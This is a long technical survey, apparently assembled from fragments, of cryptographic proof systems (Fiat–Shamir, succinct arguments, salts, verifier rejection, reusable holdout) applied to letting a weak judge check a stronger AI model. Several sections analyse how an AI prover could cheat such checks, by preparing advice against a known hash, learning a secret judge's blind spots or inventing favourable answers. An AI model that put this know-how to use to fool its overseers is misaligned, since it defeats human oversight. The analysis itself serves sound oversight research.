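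In both constructions, the certificate's size and checking time grow with a power of log T instead of T. For a computation of a trillion steps, log₂ T is about 40, and doubling the number of steps adds 1 to it.

Such a certificate would suit a developer who has both the grading program and the model's 10,000 answers and wants proof that the program's result was "pass". If the developer never receives the answers, the certificate doesn't cover the claim "I have 10,000 answers that this program passes". Theorists call the class of such claims about hidden evidence NP.

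### The Gentry–Wichs barrier

In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed that no black-box reduction can derive the adaptive soundness of short certificates for all of NP from a falsifiable assumption, unless that assumption is false. Their result assumes that NP contains sufficiently hard problems.

Like the later proof by Bitansky and colleagues, theirs uses an ordinary program that imitates an imaginary attacker with unlimited computing power. Here the attacker produces false claims with convincing certificates. Because the certificates are so short, the attacker can choose them so that no efficient test distinguishes its output from true claims with honest certificates. An ordinary program can generate those true claims and certificates by starting from the evidence.

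The barrier doesn't show that short certificates for NP are unsafe. It limits how their safety can follow from standard assumptions, and it leaves several ways round. *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, an early version of a paper by Guan and Yogev, lists the main ones:

- One can settle for non-adaptive soundness, as Sahai and Waters did in 2014 with indistinguishability obfuscation.
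- One can assume much more hardness. Recent constructions achieve adaptive soundness in this way, but they still need the full power of obfuscation.
- One can cover only part of NP, such as large batches of similar claims, or claims whose falsehood has a suitable logical proof.
- One can add a new conjecture. In 2026 Devadas and colleagues built short certificates for NP from LWE and an unproven hypothesis about polynomials over the real numbers.

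### Micali's certificates and their shadows

None of the approaches on that list shows whether Micali's original construction, Kilian's protocol with a real hash function, can ever be safe. Bartusek and colleagues showed that some choices of its components make it unsound with every Fiat–Shamir hash function. The September 2026 revision of *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) proves that other choices make it sound.

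Their idea is to bind the prover to a short summary of its proof string, called a *shadow*, that determines whether the verifier would accept for each random choice. The early version of the paper gives a simple way to make one. Suppose the verifier of the redundant proof format has a million possible random choices and rejects a false proof on at least half of them. The choices are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and a new verifier picks a random block and accepts only if every choice in it leads to acceptance. At least half of the blocks contain a rejection, so the new verifier still rejects a false proof at least half the time. The shadow is a list of 1,000 bits, one for each block.

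The prover still commits to the whole string with a short value, so many strings share each commitment. But Guan and Yogev use a special commitment that allows only one shadow per commitment, and that shadow marks at most half of the blocks as passing. Parallel repetition makes the bad challenges rare, and because they form a product set, a hash function based on LWE can avoid them.

The result is a succinct argument for all of NP with non-adaptive soundness. In the early version, a certificate for a logic puzzle with n variables is roughly √n long, times a factor that depends on the security parameter. The known construction of the special commitment needs strong assumptions such as indistinguishability obfuscation. If someone built the commitment from LWE alone, the whole construction would need only LWE.

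The theorem rules out an attack that works for every choice of components, but it does not establish whether the hash trees and hash functions in current products are safe.

### Provers with little time

Arguments might be easier to protect if the prover has very little time. *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies provers that are circuits with few layers, which therefore can't perform long chains of dependent steps.

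For statistically sound proofs, the restriction helps. If NC¹ differs from ⊕L/poly, a correlation-intractable hash function can be constructed for relations in which constant-degree polynomials give the bad challenges. The hash function is safe against provers in NC¹, the class of circuits whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and a circuit with a constant number of layers can compute it. The assumption is much weaker than LWE, because it only requires that some problem in ⊕L/poly be hard for NC¹ circuits on some inputs.

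Restricting cheating provers to shallow circuits hardly helps for arguments. Suppose that shallow circuits, meaning those with a constant number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and parity gates, can compute a function that is collision-resistant against all efficient attackers. Then for every efficient hash function, there is an argument that is sound when run interactively but that a shallow circuit can cheat when the hash function generates the challenges. If the collision-resistant function only needs to withstand shallow circuits, there is also a single argument that is sound against those circuits when run interactively but fails with every hash function they can compute.

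The positive result has little direct use for AI certificates, since a model that can run programs isn't limited to a few layers of computation. The negative results are more informative because they show that even drastic limits on a prover's time would not, in general, make Fiat–Shamir safe for arguments.

### Cost, and some simpler functions

The hash functions with the best proofs are too slow for everyday use, and their keys are too large. In the lattice scheme that Peikert and Shiehian build on, a commitment to one bit is a table of n by n·log₂ q numbers modulo q. If n is 600 and each number takes 32 bits, the table takes about 46 megabytes. A bad-challenge function described in a million bits would need a key of about 46 terabytes, and hashing one message would mean computing with those tables. SHA-256 needs no key and hashes a short message in well under a millisecond. The difference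 matters most for succinct arguments, because their verifier must also compute the hash.

In some protocols, a much simpler function is enough. *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?* (Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, 2021) shows that in Vadim Lyubashevsky's lattice-based identification scheme, the challenge can be the prover's first message written in binary. Under the SIS assumption, a forger still fails on randomly chosen instances, because the necessary hardness comes from the protocol itself. For Schnorr signatures on short messages, in an idealised model of the group, it is enough to add the first message, the text being signed and a random key modulo a prime.

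They also proved that any hash function that works for a natural class of protocols, including Blum's, must itself contain some cryptographic hardness. The soundness of most practical systems still depends on the assumption that the hash functions they use, such as SHA-2, behave like random oracles.

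## What changes when the prover is a frontier AI model?

The random oracle argument assumes that the prover knows nothing about the hash function until the attack begins. The constructions based on LWE or DDH assume that the prover cannot solve a particular mathematical problem. A frontier AI model puts both assumptions in doubt. Its developers trained it long after SHA-256 became public, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed.

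### Preparing for a known hash function

An attacker who knows which hash function a target uses can do most of the work in advance. Password thieves, for example, hash billions of likely passwords once, store the results in a compact form called a rainbow table, and use it to look up stolen hashes. *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, by Dodis, Guo and Katz, describes rainbow tables as perhaps the best-known example of such preparation.

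The usual security proof for the Fiat–Shamir transform doesn't cover a prover that starts with notes about the random oracle. The proof relies on *lazy sampling*, which means drawing each of the oracle's outputs only when the prover requests it. A prover with notes may already know something about outputs it hasn't requested. *Random Oracles and Auxiliary Input* (Unruh, 2007) proposed a stricter model that allows such notes, and adapted lazy sampling to it.

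Cryptographers call this the *auxiliary-input random oracle model*. An attack in it has two stages:

1. Someone with unlimited time reads the complete table of the oracle's outputs and writes down S bits of advice.
2. The attacker receives the advice and the target, and makes at most T queries to the oracle.

For an AI prover, the advice could be stored in the model's weights or in files it can read. A trillion 16-bit weights hold about 2^44 bits, and a petabyte of files holds about 2^53 bits.

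The first stage is unrealistically generous, since no training run could read a table with 2^256 rows, but a stricter limit is hard to define. Every hash function that shortens its input has collisions, so a very short program that prints a collision for SHA-256 must exist, even if nobody knows it. *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input* (Dodis, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary random oracle model overly optimistic about attackers with advice, because it often suggests more security than any real hash function can provide.

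### What a fresh salt restores

*Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019) bounds how much the advice can help. It compares the prepared attacker with a simpler one that may choose the oracle's outputs for P inputs, while all other outputs stay random. If P is about S × T, the prepared attacker's chance of success at tasks such as forging a proof or finding a collision is at most about twice the simpler attacker's.

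This alone does not protect a protocol with one challenge. The simpler attacker can pick a false claim and a first message, set the hash of the two to a bad challenge, and win every time. The prepared attacker can also win every time by storing one forged certificate.

The standard defense for passwords works here too. A *salt* is a random string that goes in front of every hash input. Suppose someone other than the prover draws a salt of s bits after the preparation has ended. The P chosen outputs cover at most P of the 2^s possible salts, so the new salt is among them with probability at most P/2^s. Otherwise, the advice is useless and the prover has to search for a bad challenge in the ordinary way. Its total chance of cheating successfully is at most about

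2 × (S·T/2^s + (T + 1)·ε).

The first term comes from the advice, and the second is the ordinary bound for a prover that keeps retrying. For a model with 2^44 bits of advice, 2^64 queries, a 256-bit salt and an ε of 2^−128, the first term is 2^−148 and the second is 2^−64. The total is about 2^−63, only twice the bound for a prover that hasn't prepared. With a 128-bit salt, the first term would be 2^−20, so the extra 16 bytes of salt are worthwhile.

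Salting still leaves a prepared attacker with a small advantage. SHA-256 processes long inputs block by block, and Coretti and colleagues showed that for salted functions of this design, a prepared attacker could find collisions with about 2^85 units of work and storage instead of 2^128 hashes. The attack would need trillions of terabytes of storage, so it is not a practical concern.

Preparation is a more realistic threat when the soundness error is large, as it is when a person does the checking. In the contract example, if 1% of the 10,000 answers are wrong, a lawyer's check of 2,400 of them has a soundness error of about 2^−40. A model that knows the contract and the questions months ahead has enough time to make 2^40 attempts. But if the model receives a fresh salt and must return the root within one second, a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second gives it at most about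 2^30 attempts, and so at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the check with those wrong answers.

A salt gives less protection as it ages, because anyone can start preparing for it once it is public. It should therefore be newer than the model's weights and any files the model can use. The prover also must not choose the salt, since it could pick one for which it has already stored a forgery.

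A new salt also leaves the other public parameters unchanged. Coretti, Dodis and Guo (2023), in *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models*, point out that preparation speeds up attacks on discrete logarithms as well. An attacker can therefore still prepare against commitments that use a well-known elliptic curve, no matter how often the salt changes.

### What AI models broke in 2026

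A model that can solve the underlying mathematical problem doesn't need stored advice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI models can find new attacks. It describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which was then a candidate for standardisation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), people mainly managed the project and verified the computations, and contributed little cryptographic expertise.

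For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the estimated work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, which ordinary computers can easily perform. For the larger versions, Anthropic's estimates fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, so attacking them remains impractical (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising a disguised lattice, a different problem from LWE and SIS. Anthropic said the attack does not extend to other NIST schemes. It also reported an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds. Neither attack affected any system in use.

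Models can also break a scheme without solving the hard problem behind it. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents search published papers for weaknesses and then reviewed the findings. Eight constructions failed, each because the designers had misused an assumption, not because the assumption itself was false. One recurring fault was an encoding that doesn't mark where one input ends and the next begins, which is also known to break the Fiat–Shamir transform. A capable prover may therefore find a mistake in the protocol or its code long before it can solve LWE.

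### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at two companies disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known assumptions in the theory of computation. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions can be true. It states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, with a computer-checked proof. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October without human input, writing about 14 million tokens (word fragments). OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October.

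Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For m conditions it is a polynomial in n + m, multiplied by

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent still grows almost as fast as n. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which includes every formula a computer could store.

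Fortnow explains that many results in complexity theory relied on ETH or its stronger version, SETH. These results have lost that support, though they may still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of towns, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also falls far short of showing that all problems in NP have subexponential algorithms.

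None of the correlation-intractable hash functions described above relies on ETH. Barak, Ong and Vadhan's assumption about problems solvable in exponential time sounds similar but is different. However, researchers soon used the new algorithm to attack lattice problems and discrete logarithms, which do matter for certificates.

### Learning with errors

LWE comes in structured and unstructured forms. The structured forms add algebraic patterns that make keys smaller and computation faster, and NIST's new encryption and signature standards use them. Peikert and Shiehian's hash function relies on the unstructured form.

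On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results on lattices. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released a statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems in time about n^O(log n), far below exponential, when the number of structured components is fixed. But even for the smallest versions of the NIST standards, the attack would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises current users of the standards to do nothing for now. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but does not know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break.

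Anthropic reported no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical basis of these systems. The review group called this meaningful evidence for their security against quantum computers.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps in two parameter ranges, one with unusually small errors and the other with an unusually large modulus. Hu's analysis doesn't cover the usual theoretical setting, where the error size and the modulus both grow polynomially in n. The ordinary LWE assumption rules out only polynomial-time attacks, so the algorithm doesn't contradict it.

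There are also classical attacks on structured LWE based on the ETH refutation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents one that ChatGPT wrote up under Smart's direction. It is faster than exponential only for astronomically large problems, so it gives no practical advantage.

### Discrete logarithms and standard hash functions

Elliptic curves are a more immediate worry. Bulletproofs and KZG commitments both depend on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms on these curves. A prover that could compute them could open a commitment in more than one way, even with a live verifier.

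In late October, researchers in Bochum posted a classical algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that builds on the ETH refutation. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that the algorithm takes an expected 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps for a curve over a b-bit prime field, whereas earlier general methods took exponential time. The paper gives no cost for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve on which the best earlier methods need about 2^128 operations. For large b, the new running time still exceeds 2^(b^c) for every fixed c below 1, so it does not contradict the subexponential form of DDH behind the 2023 succinct arguments.

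At the start of December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. According to the press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in current use. The NSA did not describe the discoveries, and specialists disagree about what they are.

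Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The advisory tells operators to look for such curves and for pairing-based cryptography, which includes KZG commitments. It still accepts the larger curve P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list would look much the same without a new attack.

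*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told readers to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. US officials said the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat. Until the details are public, a developer who wants a certificate to withstand a frontier model has good reason to avoid 256-bit curves.

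None of these results is an attack on SHA-2 or SHA-3, the standard hash functions. The advisory's list includes no hash function, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the list covers key exchange, signatures and certificates for websites and users.

### Soundness against any prover

A statistically sound interactive proof needs no estimate of what the prover can compute. In the live sumcheck protocol, a model that could invert SHA-256 and solve LWE would have no better chance of getting a favorable random point than any other prover.

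The Fiat–Shamir version lacks this protection. Some false claims almost certainly hash to a favorable point, so the verifier has to know whether the prover is able to find them. (Peikert and Shiehian's structured key is an exception, but it requires a trusted party.)

Some protocols are not statistically sound even with a live verifier. The spot check, for example, still depends on its hash tree. The table shows which protocols would remain sound if the prover made either of two possible breakthroughs.

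| Protocol | Prover can steer the Fiat–Shamir hash | Prover can find collisions in the hash tree |
|---|---|---|
| Live sumcheck on data the verifier holds | Sound | Sound |
| Live spot check with a hash tree | Sound | Unsound |
| Sumcheck with hashed challenges, on data the verifier holds | Unsound | Not affected |
| Spot check with hashed challenges | Unsound | Unsound |

Designers normally judge a prover's limits from published attacks. This works less well when the prover may be better at cryptanalysis than the researchers who published them. The public learned of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm eleven days after a model found it, and the discoveries behind the NSA's advisory are still secret. A verifier could therefore rely on an assumption that the prover can already break.

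Later breakthroughs also affect live proofs and certificates differently. If an attack on the hash function appears in 2030, a verdict that a live verifier reached in 2026 remains as reliable as it was, because nobody can go back and cheat in an exchange that has already ended. A certificate dated 2026 could have been forged using the attack and backdated, so it remains as reliable as it was only if the reader has independent evidence that it existed before anyone, including the model, knew the attack.

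## Does soundness survive when the same verifier is used many times?

Whether soundness survives repeated use depends mainly on whether the verifier keeps a secret from one use to the next. If certificates can be checked publicly, the prover can run the check itself and learns nothing new from the verdict. But if the verifier uses a secret key, the prover may learn something about the key each time the verifier accepts or rejects a certificate, so a guarantee that holds for the first certificate may fail after many uses.

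### Verifiers without a lasting secret

If a live verifier draws new challenges each time, old challenges are useless to the prover, so the verifier has no lasting secret to protect. Repeated use only gives the prover more attempts. If each false claim passes with probability at most ε, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one of N false claims passes is at most Nε.

Suppose a model submits a million false claims a day for a year. With a soundness error of 2^−20 per claim, as in Fiat and Shamir's smart cards, the verifier could accept about 350 of them. With 2^−40, the chance that even one passes is at most about 1 in 3,000, and with 2^−128, about 1 in 10^30.

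For Fiat–Shamir certificates, the number of submissions hardly matters. After N submissions, the random oracle bound rises only from (q + 1)ε to (q + N)ε, where q, the number of hashes, is usually far larger than N. The risk doesn't grow when one published random string is used for all claims of a given length, because the error already covers every claim. But if the string allows a false certificate, the prover can submit that certificate repeatedly.

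Repeated attempts matter most when a person does the checking. Suppose a model can submit a new list with 1% wrong answers after each rejection, and the lawyer checks 200 newly drawn positions each time. The model's chance of getting a list accepted is 13% with one attempt and 51% with five. To keep the total risk below 1%, the lawyer needs to check about 460 positions per list if the model gets one attempt, and about 1,150 if it gets a thousand.

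### What a verdict reveals about a secret

A *designated verifier* holds a secret key that it needs to check proofs. Such keys let a verifier hide its questions from the prover. For many years, they were also needed to base short certificates for ordinary computations on standard assumptions. Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues (2018) reported in *Non-Interactive Delegation for Low-Space Non-Deterministic Computation* that certificates without a secret key relied on indistinguishability obfuscation or other non-standard assumptions.

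Suppose the lawyer draws 200 positions once, keeps them secret and uses them for every list, telling the model only whether the list passed. Once a list with 1% errors has passed, its 100 errors must all be in positions that the lawyer never checks, so the model can put errors there in every later list. If the model scatters its errors at random, getting the first such list passed takes seven or eight attempts on average.

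Each yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit. The lawyer's list contains about 1,400 bits, so learning all of it would take at least that many verdicts. The model needs far fewer because it only has to find some positions that aren't on the list.

The one-bit limit does give a general bound. Suppose a prover sees Q verdicts and then gets a false certificate accepted with probability δ. Another prover, which sees no verdicts, could guess all Q of them and carry on in the same way. Its guesses are all right with probability 2^−Q, so it succeeds with probability at least 2^−Q × δ. If soundness for a single certificate limits this to ε, then

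δ ≤ 2^Q × ε.

With an ε of 2^−128, the bound is still 2^−100 after 28 verdicts, but after 128 verdicts it is 1, which is no guarantee.

Cryptographers call this the *verifier rejection problem*. In the scheme by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, and in similar earlier ones, a prover can learn the entire key by watching the verdicts on many specially made proofs.

### Hiding the verdict or replacing the key

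This problem came up early in work on outsourcing computation. In 2010 Gennaro, Gentry and Parno published a scheme in which a client does a large one-time computation for a program, then has an untrusted worker run the program on many inputs and checks each result with little computation. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, 2010) pointed out that the scheme stays sound only as long as the worker doesn't learn that the client has rejected a proof.

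Their own construction starts from a simple check. The client runs the program on a secret random input r and stores the result. Later it sends the worker the real input and r in random order, and accepts only if the worker's result for r matches the stored one. If both inputs come from the same distribution, the worker can't tell them apart and cheats successfully at most half the time. Encrypting the inputs extends this to any real input, and repetition reduces the error. With ten encrypted copies of the real input and ten stored checks, a cheating worker has to identify which ten of the 20 are the real input, out of 184,756 possible choices.

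A worker that recognises the stored checks can answer those correctly and give false answers to the rest, so the client can use the checks only once. To make them reusable, Chung and colleagues used an idea from Gennaro, Gentry and Parno and ran the whole exchange inside another layer of encryption. This hides the checks from the worker, but the client's verdicts may still reveal information about them.

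The client can keep its verdicts secret, but this is difficult in practice because repeating a job or withholding payment reveals the verdict. Alternatively, it can repeat the preparation after every rejection. This works because, until the first rejection, the worker sees only acceptances, which it could have assumed anyway. With this approach, the chance that a false certificate passes among Q certificates is at most Qε instead of 2^Q × ε. For a million certificates, an error probability of 2^−128 grows only to about 2^−108.

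A worker can, however, force a new preparation by sending one bad proof. Chung and colleagues reduced the client's work by having a worker do most of the preparation in a four-message exchange. They also described a pipelined version that avoids the delay after a rejection. This version stays sound even if the worker learns the verdicts, but it tolerates only occasional faults.

*Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) presents two schemes. In the first, the client sends a single message at the start, and the worker then sends each result with a certificate. The second needs a new message from the client for every input. The researchers say the second scheme has *robust soundness*, meaning that a worker can't get a false result accepted even if it learns whether the client accepted each earlier result.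 The proof relies on an unusual assumption about how any attacker must carry out certain calculations.

*How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) needs only the more standard assumption that a client can fetch a database entry without revealing which one, even to attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. Its scheme covers every polynomial-time computation. The verifier encrypts each question under a separate new key, and the prover computes the answers without decrypting the questions. The prover can still coordinate its answers in subtle ways, and the method is unsound for some proof formats. *Delegation for Bounded Space*, by the same researchers, showed that the method is sound if the format tolerates such coordination. The prover can safely learn whether each proof was accepted if the verifier chooses new questions and keys for every claim, because nothing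 it learned about the old ones helps it.

In the scheme from Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai (2016), *Non-Interactive RAM and Batch NP Delegation from any PIR*, the verifier publishes one key instead of sending new messages. Any prover can use the key for any number of claims, even claims chosen after reading it. But this brought the rejection problem back. If provers learn whether the verifier accepted their malicious proofs, the verifier has to generate a new key.

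Public certificates avoid the problem entirely. Paneth and Rothblum built them in *Publicly Verifiable Non-Interactive Arguments for Delegating Computation* (2014), using a new assumption about a kind of encoding, but the known candidates for that encoding later turned out to have flaws. In 2021, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin built public certificates based on LWE, so an ordinary computation no longer needs a designated verifier, at least in theory.

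### Reusable soundness

For zero-knowledge proofs, the gap between the assumptions needed for one use and for many was especially wide. Designated-verifier proofs that are safe for one use have been known since 2006 and need only public-key encryption. Before 2019, every reusable scheme for all of NP relied on assumptions that were already enough to build proofs anyone can check.

Three groups independently closed this gap in 2019 with similar constructions: Quach, Rothblum and Wichs in *Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH*; Couteau and Hofheinz in *Designated-Verifier Pseudorandom Generators, and their Applications*; and Katsumata, Nishimaki, Yamada and Yamakawa.

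Quach and colleagues define reusable soundness through a game:

1. A trusted setup produces public parameters for everyone and a secret key for the verifier.
2. The prover reads the parameters. It may then submit up to Q claims with proofs, one after another, and see each verdict. Q can be any fixed polynomial in the security parameter.
3. The prover names a claim and gives a proof.

The scheme is sound if even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a negligible probability of making a false final claim that the verifier accepts. This definition includes adaptive soundness, because the prover chooses that claim last.

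The definition describes something new only if Q is limited. With unlimited verdicts, a prover with unlimited computing power could try every possible proof of every false claim. The scheme would then be sound only if the verifier rejected all of these proofs, in which case its key would not need to be secret.

The constructions rely on a check that Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup introduced in 1998. It uses a group with a prime number p of elements and two public elements, g and h. The prover sends two elements, u and v, and claims that u = g^y and v = h^y for the same exponent y. The verifier keeps two random numbers, a and b, secret and publishes the key K = h^a·g^b. An honest prover also sends K^y. The verifier compares this with v^a·u^b, which equals K^y if the claim is true.

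If the claim is false, exactly p pairs (a, b) fit K, and each gives a different value of v^a·u^b, so even a prover that can compute discrete logarithms has to guess the right answer. Each rejection rules out only one of the p pairs, so the probability that any of Q guesses succeeds is at most Q/p. For a p of about 2^256 and a trillion guesses, this bound is about 2^−216. The prover learns nothing from verdicts on true claims, because it can predict them.

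Quach and colleagues use many such checks to build a supply of random bits that the prover can reveal one at a time but can't alter. A technique from around 1990 turns these bits into a proof of any claim in NP. The prover still has some influence over the bits because it picks a short commitment that determines them. The error is therefore kept small enough for a union bound over all possible commitments, the same counting argument that protects a published string.

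CDH, the assumption in the paper's title, is that nobody who sees g, g^a and g^b can feasibly compute g^(ab). Only the secrecy of the prover's evidence depends on CDH. A model that could break elliptic curves might therefore read the hidden evidence in other provers' proofs, but it couldn't get a false claim accepted. The main drawback for a weak verifier is the length of these proofs, which are designed to hide evidence rather than to save checking time.

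Later work weakened the case for secret keys here too. Also in 2019, Peikert and Shiehian constructed public proofs from LWE. Couteau, Jain and colleagues obtained public proofs from a stronger form of CDH in *A Note on Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge from CDH*, but their theorem guarantees soundness only for infinitely many values of the security parameter, not all.

When the verifier must keep a secret, it can still use that secret differently for each claim. *On The Round Complexity of Secure Quantum Computation* (2020) describes a reusable scheme for claims whose evidence is a quantum state. The verifier computes its random choices for each claim from a secret key and the text of the claim, so what the prover learns from one claim doesn't help it with another.

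### The same problem in statistics

Analysts have a similar problem when they test many ideas on the same data. Suppose a developer wants to predict which passages the lawyer will reject, and has 10,000 passages with the lawyer's verdicts. The developer tries 399 independent yes-or-no signals, all of them worthless. By chance, most will be right between 49% and 51% of the time on these passages. The developer reverses the signals that score below 50% and takes the majority vote of all 399. The vote is right about 56% of the time on the same passages, but it would be right only half the time on new ones.

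If the developer had fixed 400 questions beforehand, the chance that any answer was off by more than 2.5 percentage points would have been at most 0.3%. The answer to the last question is wrong because that question depends on the earlier answers, which introduced small chance patterns from this data set into the vote.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues identified this dependence as a central problem and began the field of *adaptive data analysis*. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026), which is mainly about certifying such analyses, summarises what is known. To answer k questions to within a fixed tolerance, an analyst needs about log k data points if the questions are chosen beforehand, but the best methods need about √k if each question may depend on earlier answers. Going from a hundred questions to a million therefore roughly triples the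 data needed in the first case and multiplies it by about a hundred in the second.

In the example, the false gain grows with √(k/n) for k signals and n passages, so an analyst who reports exact averages needs data in proportion to k. Better methods reduce this to √k by adding random noise to each answer, using a technique called differential privacy, which ensures that no single data point has much effect on the answers. Hardt and Ullman in 2014 and Steinke and Ullman in 2015 proved lower bounds showing that √k is essentially the best possible in general.

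An analyst who rarely overfits can do much better with the *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues also published in 2015. The analyst can look freely at a training set but can query a second set, the holdout, only through a program. For each question, the program compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with some noise and counts one use against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the analyst needs a new holdout.

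With two sets of 10,000 passages and a threshold of four percentage points, the program would almost certainly use the training set to answer all 399 questions about single signals. The vote would score about 56% on the training set and 50% on the holdout, so the program would report about 50% and deduct one from the budget. The size of the holdout has to grow roughly with the square root of the budget, but only with the logarithm of the total number of questions. The method works for much the same reason as Cramer and Shoup's check, which is that the other party could have predicted most of the answers.

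### Training a model on the verdicts

A developer who trains a model on a verifier's verdicts can't hide them from the model. A training run may use a million verdicts. The table gives the proven limits on the chance that at least one false claim passes.

| Verifier | Error for one use | After a million verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Live, with new challenges each time | 2^−128 | At most about 2^−108 |
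| One published string for all claims | 2^−100 | At most 2^−100 |
| Secret key, safe for one use, replaced after every rejection | 2^−128 | At most about 2^−108 |
| Secret key, safe for one use, never replaced | 2^−128 | No guarantee |
| Cramer and Shoup's check, with p about 2^256 | 2^−256 | At most about 2^−236 |

These limits hold for any training method. For arguments, the computing power spent on training counts as the prover's own, so it has to stay within what the security assumption allows.

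Soundness limits how often a false claim passes, but it doesn't determine what a model learns from the ones that do. If the lawyer draws 200 new positions each time, a list with 1% errors earns at most 13% of the reward for a correct list, on average. That favors correct lists if the model can produce them. If it can't, training may still reinforce whichever faulty lists pass.

The statistical results apply directly when a developer uses one fixed set of graded examples both to improve a model and to measure its accuracy. Ngo and Kim note that gradient descent, the usual training method, can be written as a series of questions about averages, each depending on the answers before it. The guarantee of accurate answers from about √k data points therefore covers such training if the developer adds the required noise. The lower bounds are less informative here because they come from analysts designed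 to overfit as badly as possible, and ordinary training may not do so.

A judge's fixed blind spot is only analogous to a secret key. If the lawyer always overlooks a certain kind of harmful clause, a model trained on enough verdicts may find that weakness, but no theorem in this section limits how quickly that happens. The proofs for the spot check assume that the lawyer judges each opened answer correctly, and drawing new positions doesn't help if the lawyer would miss the clause in every one of them. Replacing the lawyer isn't quite equivalent to replacing the key either, since a second lawyer with the same training may overlook the same clause.

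## Which AI safety protocols assume fresh randomness?

Most proposals for letting a weak judge check a stronger AI model use random draws. The draw usually has to come after the model has committed itself, and it can then be public, but in one recent protocol it comes first and has to stay secret. The simplest form of debate between two models needs no randomness, so the verifier can publish its whole procedure in advance.

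### One model and a human judge

The contract spot check comes from a longer protocol by Chen and colleagues, in which a program reviews the contract and puts questions to a human judge along the way. The protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier draws a key for the hash tree and the parameters for a succinct argument, and sends them to the model.
2. The model runs the whole program, predicting the judge's answer to every question. It sends the root of a hash tree over the list of questions and answers.
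3. Using Kilian's argument, the model proves that it knows a list matching the root, and that with those answers the program asks exactly those questions and accepts.
4. The verifier draws 2/ε positions at random. The model opens them, and the judge answers each opened question. The verifier rejects if any answer differs from the model's.

Step 3 checks only that the list is consistent with the program. A model could invent favorable answers and still pass this step, because the program would accept if the judge gave those answers. Only step 4 compares the list with the judge's actual answers. As in the simple spot check, the positions can be made public only after the model has sent the root.

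If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the probability that 2/ε openings miss them all is below 1/e², or about 13.5%. Chen and colleagues add the small chance that the model breaks the cryptography and round up generously to a soundness error of 1/2.

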